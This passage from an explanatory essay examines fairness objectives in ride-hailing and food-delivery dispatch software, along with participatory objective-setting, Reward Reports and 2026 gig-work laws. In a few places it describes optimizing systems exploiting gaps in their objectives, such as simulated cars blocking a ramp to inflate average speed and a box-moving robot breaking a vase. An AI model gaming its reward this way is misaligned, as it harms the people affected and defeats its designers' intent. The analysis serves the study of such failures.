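Letting the lowest earner choose first made incomes almost equal, but mostly by making drivers poorer. The median pickup distance rose from 1.0 to 3.9 kilometers. In Bokányi and Hannák's simulation, a similar rule equalized incomes without lowering the average, probably in part because it was limited to cars within a kilometer of the rider.

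Joint matching with λ = 1 reduced inequality, raised total income and shortened pickups, but most of the improvement came from replacing a crude rule. Joint matching with λ = 0, which ignores drivers' incomes, improved total income and pickup distance even more. Compared with that version, λ = 1 cut inequality by about 14 percent, lowered total income by 0.7 percent and lengthened pickups by 3.4 percent. The reduction in inequality is still worth these losses. Sühr and colleagues call the improvement in pickups an artifact of the data, because drivers happened to end up closer to later passengers.

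Equal monthly income also isn't obviously fair, since some drivers work much longer than others. When the lowest earner chose first, drivers who worked more hours earned less per hour. The researchers then tried to equalize income per active hour. With λ = 1, inequality in hourly income rose to more than five times its level under the nearest-taxi rule, which was a specification failure by their own standard.

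The objective compared every driver with the highest hourly earner so far, including drivers who had since gone offline, so the target could become unreachable. The software narrowed the gap by giving trips to drivers with few hours of work, whose hourly averages were easiest to raise, while drivers with many hours received almost none. A 10-kilometer trip adds about 1 kilometer to the hourly average of a driver with 10 hours of work, but only 0.1 for a driver with 100 hours. Giving equal weight to pickup distance avoided the problem. The researchers also suggest comparing drivers only with others who are currently free.

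### Fairness terms or shared income

Penalizing the spread of incomes can also lead software to reduce the income of better-off drivers without helping anyone else. Suppose two drivers earn $100 and $200, and the objective is total income minus 0.05 times the variance. The score is 300 − 125 = 175. If the software gives the second driver worse trips and she earns only $150, the score rises to 250 − 31 = 219, although nobody has gained. Alpha-fairness avoids this because lowering one driver's income while the others' stay the same always lowers the score.

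Raman, Shah and Dickerson saw something similar in *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (2021), where they simulated shared rides using New York taxi records. They compared four objectives: requests served, total income, total income minus a penalty on the variance of drivers' incomes, and total income minus a penalty on the variance of neighborhoods' service rates (the share of each neighborhood's requests that the fleet serves).

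With 50 drivers, the penalty on unequal driver incomes raised the service rate both overall and in the worst-served neighborhood, compared with simply maximizing requests served. The researchers think this happened because drivers took more short, cheap trips, which left time for more passengers. With 200 drivers, there were not enough short trips to go around, and maximizing requests served did best on both measures. The lowest earners made no more under any other objective than they did under maximizing requests served, and the penalty narrowed the income gaps by lowering incomes at every level.

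The alternative is to leave the matching alone and share the money afterward. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that when a planner can compensate people in cash, it is natural to maximize the total, because a larger total leaves more to share.

In Raman and colleagues' scheme, each driver keeps a fraction *r* of the day's income and pays the rest into a pool. The researchers use the Shapley value from game theory as a benchmark for what each driver deserves. This value is the amount a driver adds to the fleet's income, averaged over every order in which the drivers could have joined.

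Suppose either of two drivers would earn $150 alone, but together they earn $240 because they compete for the same passengers. The first to join adds $150 and the second adds $90, so each driver's Shapley value is the average, $120. One day, by luck, one earns $160 and the other $80. If *r* is 0.5, they keep $80 and $40, and the $120 in the pool is just enough to bring both up to $120. If *r* is 0.9, the pool holds only $24, and paying it all to the unlucky driver leaves the two with $144 and $96.

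Raman and colleagues report that for some values of *r* most drivers earn close to their Shapley value and still have a reason to work hard. They also prove that the scheme guarantees a minimum wage. They say the scheme doesn't affect profitability, but this is true only if drivers keep working as before. A driver who keeps half of each extra dollar may log off earlier or switch to a rival app. Drivers would also have to trust an estimate of what the fleet would have earned without them, and only the company has the data to make one.

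### Two recent systems

*HCRide* combines a fairness term for passengers with a constraint that protects drivers. For each order, a neural network chooses among nearby drivers and learns from the reward

−(1 − w) · wait − w · average of (wait − benchmark)²

where *w* is the weight on fairness and the average covers passengers in the same region and hour. The benchmark is the wait that the paper considers fair for that region and hour. It is proportional to the usual number of passengers divided by the number of drivers who prefer to work there.

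Under this definition, much of the existing inequality counts as fair. If two districts each have 20 passengers, but ten drivers like the first and only two like the second, a fair wait in the second is five times as long. The squared term also penalizes waits shorter than the benchmark. With *w* at 0.5 and a benchmark of 15 minutes, the software's penalty is 17.5 points for a single passenger who waits 10 minutes, but only 7.5 for one who waits 14.

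The constraint limits how often and how far orders take drivers away from areas they prefer. The software infers these preferences from the places each driver has often been. But the dispatcher partly determines where drivers go, so a driver it has repeatedly sent to the airport would appear to prefer the airport.

The paper tests the system on records from Shenzhen (1.07 million orders and 1,200 vehicles) and New York (214,000 orders and 800 vehicles). Compared with Lag-TRPO, a general-purpose learning method that also handles constraints, the system cut average waits in New York by 2.02 percent, the variation in waits within regions by 5.39 percent and the share of orders outside drivers' preferred areas by 10.21 percent. In Shenzhen, the share of orders outside preferred areas fell from 18.2 percent under a simple wait-minimizing rule to about 14.7 percent, just under the researchers'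 15 percent limit.

The gain in waiting time is the least certain. In Shenzhen it was 1.77 percent over Lag-TRPO but only about 1 percent over another method, CPO. The paper shows that a better learning method can improve waits and fairness together. But it doesn't report what its own algorithm achieves with the fairness weight at zero, so it doesn't show whether waits would have been shorter without the fairness term.

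RideSkill, the September 2026 system from Zhao and colleagues, has an optional fairness setting. A language model writes the scoring rules in advance, and the dispatcher then multiplies each vehicle's match scores by

exp(−ρ · z)

where *z* is how many standard deviations the vehicle's income so far is above the fleet's average, and ρ is the strength of the correction. With ρ at 0.5, a vehicle one standard deviation below average has its scores multiplied by 1.65, and a vehicle one above by 0.61. If an order scores 1 for the first vehicle and 2 for the second, the adjusted scores are 1.65 and 1.21, and the poorer vehicle gets it. Scores can also be negative, and the multiplier pushes those further down for low earners. They therefore get a stronger claim on good orders and a weaker one on bad orders.

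Zhao and colleagues describe the mechanism as a heuristic without theoretical guarantees, but report that it worked in their Manhattan simulations without substantially affecting overall performance. The mechanism uses cumulative income, so in a real fleet a driver who had just logged on could take priority over one who had worked all day for low pay. Dividing income by hours worked would fix that, although the taxi experiment shows that hourly targets must be set carefully.

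### Why fairness often looks nearly free

Some of these efficiency losses look small because the comparison is weak. A new system usually differs from the old one in several ways at once, and gains from better matching can hide the efficiency lost to fairness. The clearest test changes only the fairness weight, as the comparison between λ = 0 and λ = 1 does.

Adding fairness also reduces efficiency only slightly when a fleet has spare capacity, as in Bokányi and Hannák's simulation. The Asian taxi company used only about 20 percent of its available capacity, so another free taxi was often close by. The simulation's results are weak evidence of what would happen on a rainy Friday evening with no taxis to spare.

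The simulations rely on records of past trips, so they also leave out riders who have given up on poor service. A fairer system might bring these riders back, which would be a benefit, but serving them could reduce the fleet's efficiency because their trips may be long and far from other passengers.

Most of these studies assume that drivers won't log off, turn down distant pickups or change their hours when the software starts sharing out income. Such responses can be expensive for the company, as they were in the model of an Asian platform that dropped its priority for committed drivers. But Sühr and colleagues suggest that more equal incomes would also keep drivers from leaving for other platforms, which would shorten waits in the long run.

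Sühr, Raman, Zhao and *HCRide* all tested their rules on past records or in simulators, not on working fleets. Some shared systems do put fairness first in practice. When bad weather reduces airport capacity in the United States, regulators have to reassign landing and takeoff slots. Bertsimas and colleagues reported in 2012 that the existing practice aimed for a division that airlines would accept as fair and did not take delays into account. But there are few airlines, and they can defend their interests in a way that thousands of separate drivers can't.

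A ride-hailing company could directly measure how much efficiency it loses by adding fairness to its objective. It would have to choose some of its cities at random, change only the fairness weight there for several months, and track riders' waits, the hourly pay of the lowest earners and the number of drivers who quit. Lyft tested its matching method by switching it on and off, which works for effects that appear within hours, but equalizing income takes weeks. Splitting the drivers of one city into two groups wouldn't work either, because extra trips for one group would come partly from the other.

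## Who sets the objective

A trial could show a company how much efficiency it would lose by adding fairness, but the company would still decide whether to accept the loss. If it refuses, one can object that the software hasn't failed, because it pursued the objective the company chose, and the people who lost out have different interests from the company's.

On this view, the term "specification failure" is misleading because it makes a dispute over money look like an engineering mistake that a better formula would fix. The term could also cover almost anything, since by the same reasoning any tool used against someone has failed that person. Some of the evidence fits the objection. Meituan reportedly ordered faster deliveries on purpose, and an Asian ride-hailing company probably earned more by favoring drivers who kept to unpopular hours.

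One reply is that public agencies make similar mistakes. Louisville's school district faced tradeoffs between drivers and service, but nobody wanted buses that brought children home at 10 p.m., so a conflict of interest doesn't explain that outcome.

Companies also reverse their own rules. Amazon extended same-day delivery to Roxbury within weeks, and Meituan now gives couriers extra time for red lights. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because critics and regulators had made the old rules harder to keep. Facebook is a better example. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reports that the company acknowledged that maximizing short-term clicks may reduce long-term use of the network, which hurts Facebook itself.

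As a rough test, if the people who set an objective would change it after seeing the results, without outside pressure, the objective failed by their own standard. If they wouldn't, the dispute is about whose interests should count. Both problems can occur together, as when companies exploited a gap in New York City's pay formula.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to a contract. Nobody can write a complete contract, which would state what each side must do in every possible situation. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People can't foresee everything, extra clauses cost money, and courts can't enforce terms that depend on facts they can't check. Objectives have gaps for similar reasons, so the paper calls misspecification "routine, predictable,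 and largely unavoidable".

Comparing software to a hired worker is imperfect, because a worker has her own interests while software starts with only the goal its designer gave it. A fleet therefore involves two incomplete agreements. The first is the company's instructions to its software, where the goal is in principle shared. The second is the laws and contracts that govern how the company treats drivers, riders and the city, where the parties' interests conflict. Fixing the instructions may do nothing to improve those laws and contracts.

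Economists sometimes advise an owner to sell the business to its manager, who then has a strong reason to run it well. The equivalent for software is to reward it for the results of the whole enterprise. A dispatch system, for example, could lose points for complaints, bad publicity and couriers who quit. This would help a company that was exhausting its couriers by mistake, but it would do little for people who live on a street full of waiting cars. It could also make the software better at finding the lowest pay that couriers will tolerate.

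The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs in which an employer can measure only part of the work. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect whatever the tests leave out, so a fixed salary can work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. It is easy to reward a car for speed but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers, so a designer may get better driving by rewarding speed less.

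A delivery company could likewise give speed less weight because it can't measure how safely couriers ride. If crashes cost the company a lot, it has good reason to do this voluntarily. If couriers and pedestrians bear most of the harm, a rule that binds every company would work better.

Contracts between people also depend on unwritten terms. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her path, because she could lose money, her reputation or her job if she broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect that AI systems will need a way to consult unwritten norms like these, since nobody could write them all into a reward. A delivery system might learn from such norms that a deadline shouldn't depend on running red lights. But a company that profits from the tighter deadline would still need a reason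 to build a system that consults them.

One result in economics is that, when a contract has a gap, joint profit is highest if the right to decide what happens belongs to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect that profit most. However, joint profit is a total, like aggregate efficiency. A food charity in Pittsburgh tried dividing the decision among the people it affected.

### Stakeholders who vote through models

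The charity 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to shelters, food pantries and similar organizations. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, each handling more than 100 donations on a busy day. A fifth of the recipients got 70 percent of the food. Always choosing the nearest recipient would save volunteers time but favor wealthier areas, where many donors are.

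Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked the people involved to decide how much distance and need should count. The participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organizations, six from donors, and six volunteers, counting a couple who answered together as one. The study took a year and had several steps:

1. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose which one should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, size, poverty, income, access to fresh food, and how much they had received recently.
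2. Software used these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor. The resulting model scores a recipient by multiplying each factor by its weight and adding up the results.
3. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Fifteen compared the two models and picked the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.
4. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the system combines the rankings in a vote.
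5. A dispatcher sees the twelve highest-ranked recipients, with each group's average ranking, and makes the final choice.

On 50 new pairs, the learned models correctly predicted participants' choices 83 percent of the time on average, compared with 78 percent for the written rules. One learned model was right only 56 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

The vote uses the Borda rule, which gives points for every position in a ranking. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place none. Almost all participants thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave staff 46 percent of the votes, recipients 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Suppose everyone in a group agrees, and the choice is between a near, a middle and a far recipient:

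| Group | Votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Near | Middle | Far |
| Recipients | 24 | Far | Middle | Near |
| Volunteers | 19 | Middle | Near | Far |
| Donors | 11 | Far | Middle | Near |

The middle recipient wins with 119 points, against 111 for the near one and 70 for the far one. If only first choices counted, the near recipient would win with the staff's 46 votes. The Borda rule tends to favor options that most groups find acceptable.

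Lee and colleagues then ran the system on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers':

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini coefficient) | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Share of donations to the half that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

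Choosing recipients at random would have given a Gini coefficient of 0.32. Busy dispatchers tended to pick organizations they had used recently, which left room to improve both fairness and distance. The shorter distances therefore don't show that there was no trade-off between the two.

The process also corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared most about short drives. Some volunteers gave recipients' needs just as much weight, and one staff member wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from those who complained. An objective based on the staff's assumption would have been a specification failure by the charity's own standard.

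How the researchers asked also affected the answers. Another staff member favored poorer areas when she wrote rules but gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs, a task that reminded her of daily operations. She chose the model built from her comparisons, though either model could reasonably count as her real view.

The people who eat the food had no vote, so the researchers relied on recipient organizations to speak for them, partly because the charity had no contact details for those people. All but one of the participants were white. The results come from past records, and Lee and colleagues say field use is their next step.

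A ride-hailing company would find the method harder to adopt. The charity's groups all ranked distance among their top three factors and favored recipients in greater need, while drivers and riders would disagree much more about fares. The researchers say they haven't tested the method on polarized groups. The charity also wanted help, because its staff didn't know how to balance distance against need. A company that knows what it wants has little reason to give others a vote, and could consult them instead while keeping control. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that participatory AI projects vary widely and share no set of principles, so calling a project "participatory" doesn't show how much power participants have.

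### Keeping a record of the objective

A vote sets an objective at one moment, but the system and its surroundings keep changing. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a document that records what a system optimizes and why, along with every later revision. They argue that choosing a reward often amounts to "a political decision" about who bears which risks.

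One of their sample reports covers Project Flow, the traffic research behind the simulated highway merge. A Reward Report has six sections. For the cars that stopped on the ramp to raise average speed, the entries might look like this:

| Section | Possible entries for the merge |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact |
| Optimization intent | Goal: short commutes. Measure: average speed. Also watched: longest wait on the ramp. Known failure: cars block the ramp |
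| Institutional interface | Passengers, other drivers and the road authority, and how a stranded passenger can complain |
| Implementation | A waiting car counts as zero speed, however long it waits |
| Evaluation | Simulated results for each size of network |
| System maintenance | Review if any car waits over two minutes or the network changes, and log every revision |

The two-minute trigger may be the most useful entry, because it only requires someone to decide in advance that a long wait is a bad sign, not to predict that cars will block the ramp. Listing the goal beside the measure could also help, and might have shown Louisville's school district how far its contractor had narrowed its aims.

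The sample report on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, gives an example of a long record, with a log that begins in 1997. The site ranked films only by the rating it expected a user to give until a 2014 redesign, which gave popularity a tenth of the weight. Uber drivers have no comparable history of the formula that sets their pay.

The sample on MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, contains much less information. DeepMind hasn't released the full details, and the entry on engineering tricks reads "Not documented". Outsiders evidently can't write a full report without the developer's help.

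A cooperative developer could still leave out an inconvenient stakeholder or keep an objective that the record shows is harmful. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that one trigger for a review could be a demand from a group with the power to call for an audit. A company would have to grant that power, or a law would have to require it.

### New rules on automated management

The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes its main provisions. Companies must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance and consult workers' representatives before changing those systems. Only a human may suspend or dismiss someone. The directive also presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise.

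Wang (2026) points out in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* that the transparency rules cover restrictions on access to assignments as well as closed accounts. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of such decisions. Those who count as business users under another EU regulation must use its complaint procedures instead.

Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four missed the deadline. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by December 1. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is listed with them in the keywords of Haász's (2026) *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, eight countries, including Germany and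 Denmark, had not published a draft.

Taiwan's legislature passed a delivery law on January 6, 2026, and it took effect on July 21 (李, 2026, *《外送專法》明上路 四大部會完成相關7項配套法規同步施行*). Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's new delivery worker protection law to take effect Tuesday* (2026) calls it Taiwan's first law specifically on delivery platforms. The lawyer 陳曉鳴 (2026), in *「外送專法」正式上路重塑平台經濟勞動權益與市場公平競爭新秩序解析*, explains that platforms must pay couriers at least NT$45 per order and at least 1.25 times the minimum hourly wage for the time they spend delivering. A platform that suspends a courier must give notice, reasons and a way to appeal. CNA's *外送專法3子法公告 平台業者須檢視調整契約* (2026) reports that implementing rules also require platforms to be more open about how they assign orders.

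On June 12, 2026, the conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted Convention No. 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes it as the first global treaty with binding labor standards for gig work, covering pay, safety, social security and algorithmic management. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and Wang reports that none had by early November.

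### What disclosure and appeals can change

Appeals matter a great deal to workers who are wrongly deactivated. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of that group, or roughly one in seven of all those surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing.

An appeal usually tests whether the company applied its rule correctly. If a platform ranks couriers by deliveries per hour, a human reviewer who follows the same rule can correct a miscounted delivery, but will still rank a courier who obeys every traffic light below those who run them.

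Many harms also involve no single decision that a worker could appeal. Suppose a change in match weights cuts a driver's trips from 40 a week to 38. She may not notice, and if she does, she can't tell whether the software, weaker demand or other drivers caused the drop. Wang argues that reviewers would need records linking changes in a worker's ranking or eligibility to the work available at the time.

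Disclosure can expose errors in the objective, but the detail required depends on the kind of error. A list of the factors a system uses could show workers a scope error, such as the omission of waiting time. To spot the wrong measure, they would also need to know how the company measures each factor. To spot misweighting, they would need the weights, which companies may want to keep secret to stop people gaming the system. Uber publicly lists the factors behind drivers' fares but not their weights.

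Courts can sometimes find a system's rule itself unlawful. In 2020, a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled that Deliveroo's system discriminated against workers by reducing their access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike. In effect, the system used absence as a measure of unreliability. Those workers could rely on existing legal protections, but a driver who objects to long waits between trips probably has no comparable right.

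The EU requires companies to consult workers before changing a system, which gives workers the best chance to influence the objective. China's guidelines on changes to delivery-time estimates are similar. Consultation would be more useful if companies had to show the expected effects on waiting, pay and workload, as a good Reward Report would. A company can still proceed over workers' objections unless national law or a union agreement gives them a veto.

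A pay rule can change how dispatch software behaves without anyone seeing the code. Taiwan's minimum courier pay applies to every order, even when a courier carries two on nearly the same route. If a platform used to pay NT$45 for one order and NT$65 for such a pair, it now has to pay at least NT$90 for the pair. TechNews's *外送專法下週上路，疊單誘因恐消失、平台擬收媒合手續費* (2026) reports the industry's warning that platforms may lose their incentive to combine orders. That may be overstated, since combining orders still frees a courier for another delivery, which is valuable when couriers are scarce. But software that minimizes cost should combine fewer orders. Couriers would earn more for each pair, while platforms could pass the cost to customers and restaurants, who, like couriers, have no say in the dispatch objective.
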